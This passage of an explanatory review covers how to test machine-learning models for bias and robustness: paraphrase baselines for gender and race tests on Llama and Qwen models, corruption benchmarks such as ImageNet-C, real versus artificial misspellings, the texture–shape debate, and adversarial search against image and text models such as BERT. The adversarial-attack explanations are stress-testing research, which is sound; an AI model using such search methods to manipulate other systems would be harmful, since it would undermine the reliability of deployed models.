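Yang and colleagues reran the gender and style tests on 100 vignettes with two Llama models. They ran 120 tests, covering every combination of four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. They divided the significance threshold by 12, the number of tests in each group, to allow for chance findings (a Bonferroni correction). The targeted edit had a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase in only 5 tests, all of them for the colourful style on the 8B model. On the question about managing at home, this edit changed the answer 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

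Even the effect that survived may not be caused by style. In an example from Gourabathina and colleagues, a chemotherapy patient feels lightheaded and asks what she can do to feel better. In the colourful version, she also asks whether she should go to the emergency room. In the hedged version, she mentions low blood pressure as a possible cause and suggests drinking water. A careful clinician might answer these messages differently, so the edits are not purely stylistic.

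Such large rewrites are also hard to match with paraphrases of the same size. The typical style edit changed more than half as many tokens as the original contained. Among edits above 20%, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the tolerance, and the rest were too small. This mismatch makes the colourful style look somewhat more powerful than it is, although half of its paraphrases reached at least 97% of the target size. The gender results do not have this problem, since 196 of 200 paraphrases were within the tolerance.

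A simpler baseline is the model's own randomness. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to every prompt and checked whether each edit changed the answers more than repeating the prompt did. The table shows the number of questions, out of three, on which each edit's effect exceeded each baseline. For the paraphrase, a question counts if at least one of the five measures was significant.

| Edit | Exceeds repetition, 8B | Exceeds repetition, 70B | Exceeds paraphrase, 8B | Exceeds paraphrase, 70B |
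|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Colourful | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Of 14 effects that exceeded sampling noise, 12 did not exceed the effect of rewording. A tester who controlled only for randomness would have attributed all 14 to gender or style. The tests also differ in other ways. The repetition test uses sampled answers and measures only whether two sets of answers are distinguishable, which is easier to show. The change of baseline therefore explains some of the drop from 14 effects to 2, but Yang and colleagues do not estimate how much.

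The reanalysis weakens the explanation that the models respond to gender in particular. It does not show whether models are less stable than people, because nobody has given the paraphrases to the medical students. The comparison with students also relies on mutual information, which is low whenever nearly all the answers are the same. A model that says yes to 99 of 100 cases and never changes an answer scores only 0.06 (with natural logarithms), while a person who says yes half the time and changes one answer in ten scores 0.37. The models' answers were lopsided in this way, and Llama 3.1 8B recommended medical resources in 99% of the original cases. Part of the gap between students and models could therefore come from the measure.

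The null results also have limits, since a sample of 100 vignettes can miss a modest effect and each targeted edit has only one paraphrase to compare with. In a medical text, rewording can shift the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. If some paraphrases changed the clinical meaning, they inflated the baseline and made a real gender effect harder to detect. Yang and colleagues tested the same 8B model as the original study, but they used a different version of the 70B model and left out GPT-4 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. Gender edits were indistinguishable from rewording in this sample, but a larger one could still reveal an effect.

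### Shifts in a consistent direction

DiscrimEval tests for discrimination in 70 hypothetical decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, a visa or a job offer, where "yes" is always the good outcome for the person. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) varied the person's age, race and gender and compared the log-odds of "yes" with those for a 60-year-old white man. Claude 2.0, an early Anthropic model, favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60.

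Yang and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 3.1 70B. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which would turn a probability of 50% into 73%. Giving the person's age as 100 lowered the log-odds by 0.72. But when Yang and colleagues compared 14 demographic changes with matched paraphrases, none of the changes had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases on either Llama model. The smallest p-value was 0.007, above the corrected threshold of about 0.0036.

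This is weaker evidence against discrimination than it seems, because the tests compared only the size of the shifts. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds by one unit in half the scenarios and lowers them by one unit in the other half, while a change of race raises them by one unit in every scenario. The shifts are about equally large, but only the change of race favours a group. Tamkin and colleagues averaged signed shifts, so random effects of wording would mostly cancel out of their score. Yang and colleagues explain that Tamkin's regression does not carry over directly to their tests, because each change starts from the same reference person. They could still have compared the average signed shifts after demographic edits and after paraphrases, but they report only the average for demographic edits.

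Tamkin and colleagues had also addressed the problem of wording by rewriting the scenarios in other styles and formats, and they found the effects stable. When they conveyed race and gender through names instead of stating them, the effects were much smaller but still significant for every group except Black people. Yang and colleagues describe their result as a reanalysis on different models that does not contradict the finding on Claude 2.0.

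Their test of racial bias in pain treatment does take direction into account. It uses Q-Pain, a set of 50 vignettes in which a model decides whether to give a patient pain medication. In an initial replication with GPT-2 Large, an old model, five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant, and for four of these a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. This overlap alone proves little because two significant effects can differ greatly in size. The more informative signed regression found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian men relative to white men, with paraphrases as the baseline, in GPT-2 Large or in two newer Qwen3 models, though 50 vignettes is a small sample.

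Yang and colleagues found a clear effect when they applied the same regression to a larger set of real biographies. They selected 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from *Bias in Bios* (2019), a dataset labeled by occupation and gender. Each occupation had equal numbers of men and women. They then asked Qwen3 8B and 32B to identify the profession. Swapping a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.49 in the larger one, relative to a matched paraphrase. The p-values were far below 10⁻²⁰.

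A shift of half a unit in log-odds would lower a probability of 50% to about 38%. But the models' probabilities were rarely close to 50%, because the log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20. In the larger model, the gender swap therefore flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase, or about 31 biographies. Judged by the flip rate alone, the model seems almost unbiased, which is roughly true for someone who needs only the final label. The bias could matter more in borderline cases, or if a recruiter used the scores to rank candidates.

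Sample size also affects which measures detect the bias. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess flip rate was no longer significant (p = 0.09), while JSD and the regression still showed a clear effect. But these more sensitive measures require the model's answer probabilities, which developers of closed models often do not provide.

### Templates and natural text

Many bias tests use templates, which are fixed sentences with a slot for the name of a group. They make it easy to change only one word. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* reworded existing templates by hand, keeping their meaning, to test whether the measured bias would change. It concluded that template-based measurements of bias are unreliable.

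Even a fixed template can treat groups unequally, because the same sentence may be ordinary for one group and odd for another. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) had models classify template sentences about six racial groups as negative, neutral or positive. For each group, they calculated how often the model wrongly called positive or neutral sentences negative, and subtracted the average rate across groups. They did the same for sentences wrongly called positive. On one of three template sets, most of the models they had trained for the task wrongly called sentences about White people negative more often than average, and all of them wrongly called such sentences positive less often than average. The pattern resembled the one for African Americans and also appeared in models that classified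 the sentences from a prompt alone.

Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that this result reflects markedness, the habit of naming a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default, rather than a real bias against White people. American writers often mention that a person is Black but seldom mention that a person is White, so "a White president" is a rarer phrase than "a Black president". The templates state the race even when it is White, so they contain sentences that people would rarely write. Templates that name men or heterosexual people, who are also assumed defaults, produced similar patterns.

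This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Kohankhaki and colleagues note that a proper test would probably require training a model from scratch on text that names all groups consistently. Some templates may also change meaning when the group changes. One praises "a splendid show of" a group's heritage, and with "White" in the slot, many readers would think of white nationalism. These shifts in meaning can't be the whole explanation, because the shortage of positive labels also appeared in plain job descriptions, such as a sentence about what a White cartoonist does.

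The problem may be smaller in newer models. The gap between the groups that a model wrongly called negative most often and least often averaged 0.207 for Llama 2 13B and 0.020 for the newer Llama 3 8B, though both models are now old.

A matched paraphrase would not remove this kind of error. A paraphrase can easily match the size of a small edit such as replacing "Black" with "White", but it will normally use familiar wording. The baseline then controls for the amount of change but not for how unusual the result is. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest also testing the version without the label, for example by comparing "a White CEO" with "a CEO". This shows how much the model reacts to the label itself, although "a CEO" does not refer only to White people.

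The biographies avoid much of this problem because English pronouns mark both men and women, so neither version needs an unusual label. For race, Kohankhaki and colleagues would ideally use natural texts and identify each person's group from metadata or self-reports. But such texts differ in more than the person's group, which brings back the confounding that minimal pairs were meant to remove. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) argue in a position paper that the field still lacks a formal framework for deciding when bias test results will carry over to the behaviour of real users.

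## Algorithmic corruptions and failures on real data

A corruption is an alteration that makes an input worse without changing the correct answer, as blur does to a photograph. A program can corrupt every item in a test set within minutes, at whatever strength the tester chooses. Corruptions are also repeatable and avoid the confounding that comes with natural data. But a tester who adds artificial fog to photographs usually wants to know how a model handles real fog, which a good score on the artificial kind does not guarantee it will handle well.

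### How a corruption benchmark works

The standard example in image recognition is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The corruptions are grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital damage, and most imitate something that happens to real pictures. For example, Gaussian noise appears in dim light, and motion blur appears when the camera moves. Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the image set. Networks should not be trained on these corruptions, because the aim is to measure how well they handle damage that was absent from their training data.

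Let *E*(*f*, *c*, *s*) be the share of images that network *f* gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a reference network, AlexNet, which dates from 2012:

CE(*f*, *c*) = Σₛ *E*(*f*, *c*, *s*) / Σₛ *E*(AlexNet, *c*, *s*).

The average of this corruption error over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. A second version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, *E*₀, and so measures only the damage that the corruption does:

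Relative CE(*f*, *c*) = Σₛ [*E*(*f*, *c*, *s*) − *E*₀(*f*)] / Σₛ [*E*(AlexNet, *c*, *s*) − *E*₀(AlexNet)].

The two can disagree, as these invented error rates for fog show (in percent).

| Network | Clean | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Fog 4 | Fog 5 | Sum over fog levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44 | 56 | 64 | 73 | 80 | 87 | 360 |
| Newer network | 24 | 36 | 45 | 54 | 62 | 70 | 267 |

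The newer network's corruption error is 267/360, or 74%. Its relative corruption error is (267 − 120)/(360 − 220), or 105%. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet at every level of fog, but fog increases its error slightly more than AlexNet's. ResNet-50, a real and widely used network from 2015, had almost the same results, with an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet was mostly in general accuracy. Some later designs improved on both measures, and the large ResNeXt-101 reached an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

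"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" defines corruption robustness as a network's average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, gives all 15 corruption types equal weight, so the mean corruption error (mCE) does not predict how a network will perform with any particular camera or climate. The mCE also does not measure performance under worst-case noise, which an attacker would have to search for.

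### Corrupting text

The simplest corruptions of text rearrange or replace letters. A program can turn "noise" into "nosie" by swapping two neighbouring letters, into "nisoe" by scrambling the inner ones, into "iones" by scrambling all of them, or into "noide" by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

Synonym substitution replaces whole words, turning "Can I send them back?" into "May I return them?" Recent test suites use a language model to choose words that fit the context. Syntactic rewriting keeps most of the words but changes the construction, turning "I bought these headphones on 3 March" into "These headphones were bought by me on 3 March". The program must first parse the sentence to find which changes the grammar allows.

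Letter noise, synonym substitution and syntactic rewriting are all meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, but they fail in different ways. Letter noise can make a word unreadable. Substituting a synonym can shift the meaning or produce nonsense, as when a headphone that "has gone dead" becomes one that "has gone deceased". Syntactic rewriting is less likely to change the meaning but often produces a sentence that nobody would send.

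### Real and artificial misspellings in translation

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) was an early comparison of artificial and real misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and from texts by language learners, then replaced every word in the test text that had a recorded misspelling with its misspelled form. They scored translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with a human translation. The table gives their results for a French-to-English network that builds each word from its letters.

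| Trained on | Clean test | All letters scrambled | Keyboard slips | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled letters | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard slips | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Scrambled letters and keyboard slips | 39.2 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| Real errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |

Every kind of noise caused the network trained on clean text to fail. Training on artificial noise nearly eliminated the problem for that noise but barely helped with real errors. Testing the fourth network only on scrambled letters and keyboard slips would have made it look robust.

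Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the German errors. About 34% spelled the word as it sounds, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another 32% left out letters. None of their programs for generating errors was designed to produce either kind.

The errors in the test were real, but they were far more frequent than in most people's writing. About 40% of the French and German words and half of the Czech ones received an error. The network trained on real errors had also already seen some of the test's misspellings, because both sets came from the same lists, so its score of 36.0 is probably too high.

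*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reported a better outcome from training on a mixture of four kinds of artificial noise. This recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU score lost to natural misspellings. On the German test with the most errors, the score rose from 12.5 to 23.3. One of the two most useful kinds of noise was inserting extra letters, which Belinkov and Bisk had not tried, so their choice of noise may explain part of the earlier failure. The same training had no significant effect on MTNT, a translation test built from Reddit comments, which differ from edited text in much more than spelling.

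### Corrupted images and real ones

Taori and colleagues asked whether artificial corruptions predict failures on real images, using 204 networks. Their method removes the influence of general accuracy. A network that does better on the ordinary ImageNet test usually does better on new photographs too, whether or not anyone designed it to be robust. They fitted this trend on 78 standard networks to get β(*x*), the accuracy to expect on the new photographs from a network whose ordinary accuracy is *x*. Effective robustness is whatever a network achieves beyond that:

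ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ is accuracy on the new photographs. If the trend predicts 65% for a network and it scores 67%, its effective robustness is 2 points.

One study compared robustness to corruptions with robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that three of the study's researchers had earlier helped collect by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Among networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and for adversarial noise the correlation was −0.05. A few single corruptions, such as blur and brightness changes, predicted results on new datasets better than the average of all corruptions did, but networks trained on those corruptions gained little effective robustness on the new photographs.

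Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) responded in *The Many Faces of Robustness* by testing models on real images that differ from ImageNet in more specific ways. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. They also gathered 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Training on images distorted by two algorithms together cut ResNet-50's error on the renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same objects rose only from 7.9% to 8.0%.

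None of the methods tested helped much with some other changes. A network trained to classify North American shop fronts had an error rate of 27.2% on North American images and 56.7% on French ones, which the best method reduced only to 55.4%. On photographs showing clothing from new angles or at new sizes, no method improved performance much more than it did on the ordinary test.

The two teams' data conflict less than their conclusions. Taori and colleagues also tested the combined distortions on the renditions and measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Artificial distortions seem to predict performance on real images that differ in similar low-level ways, such as blur or unusual surface texture. They predict little about images that differ in place, subject or selection method, and ImageNetV2 images differ in selection method.

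A synthetic corruption does not always predict how a model will perform under the real condition it is named after. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a street scene with a class such as road, car or pedestrian. They compared scores on artificially corrupted images with scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The overall correlation was 0.759, but the correlation varied widely between conditions.

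| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow looks quite unlike real snow to a person, but it ranked the networks well. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

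Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on average. But they correlate raw scores, so some of the 0.759 correlation may only reflect that better networks do better on everything, an effect that Taori and colleagues subtracted. A sample of networks that ranges from weak to strong will produce a high correlation between almost any two tests. On ImageNetV2, ordinary accuracy predicts the results of standard networks almost perfectly (*r*² = 1.00 after rounding), so any test that favours good networks would appear to predict them too. Raw corruption scores can help a buyer choose between an old network and a much better new one, but they are weaker evidence for choosing between two networks that are equally accurate on clean images.

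### The dispute over texture and shape

Researchers also use artificial images to explain how a network recognises things, but these explanations are easier to get wrong. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image networks of the time, identify objects by shape or by surface texture. CNNs did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but this may be because the networks had trained on photographs and such images were too unfamiliar.

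Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images in 16 categories from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

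The usual score is the shape bias, *n*ₛ/(*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ), where *n*ₛ counts answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ counts answers that match the texture. People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. After training on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, the same type of network scored 81% and was more robust to most image distortions. The idea that CNNs have a texture bias became very influential.

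Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected to the images used to test for texture bias and to the inference drawn from the results. The texture images contained more than texture. The "bottle" texture, for instance, showed many bottles side by side. Style transfer also covered the background, so each picture contained more of the texture cue than of the shape cue. Human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape. Finally, the cue that a network follows when shape and texture conflict may not be the one it needs on an ordinary photograph.

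They instead weakened one feature at a time in ordinary pictures and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. Applying a smoothing filter to the picture reduces texture, and converting it to greyscale removes colour. The table shows accuracy after each edit as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

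| | Overall shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this dependence. The features that networks rely on also vary with the subject matter. Networks for satellite and aerial images lost much more accuracy when the filter reduced texture, while most networks for medical images were more affected by the loss of colour.

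These edits are also artificial, and they differ in strength. In a check on 800 images with nearly the same settings, smoothing left about 52% of the measured texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the measured shape. A network that relied equally on texture and shape would probably perform worse on the shuffled images. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet, which could hurt a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their edits weaken features only partly and can leave artefacts.

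Part of the disagreement is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues counted a mass of repeated bottles as texture, but by Burgert and colleagues' definitions, the outline of each bottle is a local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a basic ResNet-50 depending more on small parts of a picture than on the overall outline.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. With all 1,000 ImageNet categories available, the top answers of CNNs matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%. The shape-bias score ignores the remaining three quarters of the answers. It would also be the same for a network that recognised 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognised 80% and 20%. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many of the images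 seemed hard for both people and networks.

Kim and colleagues built a new image set that shows shape and texture in separate pictures. ResNet-50's texture bias was 0.49 on this set, compared with 0.77 on the old images. The 0.49 figure also depends on their choice of 20 categories in which one of the cues is especially easy to recognise.

ResNet-50 does give the texture answer more often on those hybrids, but this does not show that it relies mainly on texture in ordinary photographs. The suppression results suggest that it does not, so the original explanation for the effect appears to be wrong.

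### Rewritten questions and current language models

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on three benchmarks after synonym substitution and after syntactic rewriting. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, synonym substitution lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average, and syntactic rewriting lowered it by 1.64. They conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on abstract knowledge of language.

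Broken terminology probably also explains some of the drop on MMLU. In one example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow has the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs", which the program changed to "Ladder of necessities", although it was instructed to preserve technical terms. The original phrase is the name of a theory, and a psychology student might hesitate over the new one as well. On SQuAD, where models copy the answer from a passage and the program had to leave that answer intact, synonyms lowered most models' scores by 3 to 5 points. On AMEGA, a set of open medical questions, the loss was statistically significant for only 9 of the 23 models. The scales differ, so these results are not proof. The comparison also lacks a paraphrase baseline of matched size, and replacing words alters more of the vocabulary than moving them does.

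The size of a drop also depends on how far a model started above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. Gemma 3 1B fell 2.7 points from 38.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B fell 9.7 points from 86.1%. Gemma's drop was smaller in points but larger as a share of its margin above guessing, at about 20% compared with about 16% for GPT-OSS.

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 17 kinds of edit produced by GPT-4o, from a dropped letter to a rewrite in Singaporean English. For the four classification tasks, people rejected edits that were not fluent and relabelled the rest without seeing the original labels. Models were more sensitive overall to fluent changes, especially negation, than to corrupted letters, so a test suite made only of typos would overstate their robustness. Each test had only about 100 items, however, so small differences between kinds of edit could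 be due to chance.

Their score counts every item on which the model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so it can make an improvement look like a fault. When the edits replaced familiar names with names from regions that training data probably under-represents, the new names were usually easier for models to identify.

Severity is also harder to control when language models write the edits than it is in ImageNet-C, because a request for a heavy paraphrase may produce a light one. Golsefid therefore grades most edits by how much the text changed, measured as 1 − 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching characters in the two versions and *T* is their combined length. The framework sorts edits into five levels and reports a collapse point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's starting accuracy. For example, a model that starts at 95%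 collapses at the first level where it scores below 76%.

In 4,473 tests on four models, the stronger models handled paraphrase, typing noise and format changes well, but all four performed very poorly when the problem contained added conflicting instructions. Each kind of edit has its own boundaries between severity levels, so level 3 noise and level 3 paraphrase are not equally severe. The number of changed characters also doesn't measure how hard an input is or how often users send similar ones.

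The gap that Belinkov and Bisk found in artificial misspellings may remain in current tests. A program that only replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard will not produce "definately", a common misspelling. Current models have probably read that misspelling many times, so simulated slips could be harder for them than real errors, although this would need testing. To find out, the shop could take a few hundred misspelt customer messages, have somebody correct only the spelling, and compare the assistant's answers to the two versions. The errors would then be real, and the customer's hurry and vagueness would be the same in both versions.

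## Inputs found by adversarial search

An adversarial search changes an input, measures how much closer the change brings the model to a mistake, and uses the result to choose the next change. It finds failures that random corruption, which takes no account of the model, would almost never produce, but it does not show how often those failures occur in ordinary use.

### How the search works

Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. The loss *L* is a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, write the search as

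max over δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ *x*ᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel *i*.

Here δ is the change to the image and ε is the most that any pixel's value may change. A small ε is meant to keep the image looking the same to a person, so that the correct label still applies. If the model misclassifies the changed image, *x* + δ is an adversarial example.

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, whereas this search adjusts the pixels to raise it. Suppose a cat detector sees only four pixels, *x* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4), and computes the score

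*z* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₃ − 4*x*₄ + 0.7 = 0.6.

The probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) = 0.65, so the detector correctly answers "cat", with a loss of −log 0.65 = 0.44. The gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, is (−1.06, 0.71, −0.35, 1.42). With ε = 0.1, one step moves each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that increases the loss, to (0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5). The score falls to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40, so the detector now answers "not a cat". Stutz and colleagues ran up to 40 steps from each of several starting points.

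The step works because the small pixel changes all push the output in the same direction. In a linear detector with *n* equally weighted pixels, their combined effect grows with *n*. The effect of random noise of the same size typically grows only with √*n*, because the noise mostly cancels out. With 10,000 pixels, the change found by the search has about 100 times the effect of typical noise. The formula doesn't account for how likely an input is, so the result is seldom something a user would send.

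Words have no intermediate values, so attacks on text usually swap words or letters and keep the swaps that push the model toward an error. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, compared two such programs on film reviews. TextFooler queried the model 77 times per sentence on average and GeneticAttack about 3,200 times, whereas a customer might reword a complaint once or twice.

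Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, whose edits usually change the correct answer. The two methods therefore detect different faults. If the shop's assistant approved every return, no adversarial edit could change its answer to the headphone request, but the assistant would fail every contrast set that included an expired purchase.

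### What a failure says about ordinary use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples exploit patterns that really predict the label. They define a feature as any function *g* that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of *y* · *g*(*x*) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

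To see whether networks can learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They might take a picture of a dog, change it slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and label it "cat", although people would still see a dog. A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

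In that version, the researchers chose each new label at random. In a harder version, they gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%. It must have learned from the faint changes, and those changes must resemble something in real pictures of the class named by the label.

If this explanation is right, an adversarial failure is evidence about the cues a model uses on ordinary pictures. Those cues help the model classify such pictures correctly, so the failure is not evidence of a high error rate on them. A cue could still cause errors if it stopped predicting the label, for instance with a different camera, but the experiment did not test this.

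Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have other causes, and cite some that another researcher built without using non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, since a network should be able to learn good general representations from them if they are as useful as ordinary ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

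Stutz and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, the set of images that the data source can produce. They made pictures of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations, slants and sizes, so they knew which images were possible. For each adversarial example, they looked for the nearest possible image of the same letter in the same font. This was almost always the original picture, so the search had moved away from it in a direction nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

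They then searched on the manifold by changing the settings from which a program draws the picture. If *z* stands for these settings and *dec* for the drawing program, the search becomes

max over ζ of *L*(*f*(*dec*(*z* + ζ)), *y*), subject to |ζᵢ| ≤ η.

The on-manifold search produced letters that were turned, slanted or resized, all of which the dataset could have contained. These failures were much harder to find than those from the ordinary attack. When Stutz and colleagues increased the number of training pictures from 250 to 40,000, the on-manifold search succeeded less often and the error on ordinary test pictures also fell, but the ordinary attack succeeded about as often as before. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes a model makes on new data of the usual kind.

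An on-manifold failure is therefore a mistake on an input that could occur in practice, though the search does not measure how often. An off-manifold failure is little guide to ordinary accuracy, since these networks became more accurate without becoming harder to attack. The evidence comes from simple image sets, and the researchers knew the true manifold only for the letters. They approximated it for handwritten characters, clothes and faces, and the link between on-manifold failures and ordinary error was weaker for clothes. No program can generate every plausible customer message, so the distinction relies more on judgement for text.

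The two accounts may be compatible. The outline of a dog and a faint pattern typical of cats both occur in ordinary pictures, but rarely together. An attack that combines them can show that the network uses the pattern, even if the combination would never occur in deployment.

### When the attack changes the right answer

An adversarial example counts as a failure only if the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". The model's classification changed from positive to negative. The program recorded this as a successful attack, although the new classification is arguably right.

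Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that an edit preserved the meaning, and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker also found more errors after the edit than before in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

The researchers then added the grammar checker to TextFooler and required much closer similarity in meaning. Its success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% on five datasets. Most of BERT's apparent weakness had come from loose rules about which edits were allowed. The strict rules probably reject some acceptable edits too, so BERT could be somewhat weaker than the new rate suggests. Some clear failures remained. For example, BERT's classification of "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed from negative to positive when "film"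 became "films".

Loose rules had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack, but GeneticAttack did slightly better when both followed the same rules.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to five language tasks and had people check the output of the automatic ones. They report that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled people. That figure is too high because it includes examples that automatic filters removed before people saw them. The filters removed any example that did not fool all three of the models used to build the test, and any word-level example that changed more than 15% of the words. The table shows the filtering and the human check separately for five word-level attacks, in percent.

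| Task | Removed by filters | Rejected by people | Kept | Rejected, as a share of those people saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 77.6 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 53 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 80.8 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 71 |
| Inference (RTE) | 77.4 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 58 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 82.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 70 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 84.7 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 68 |

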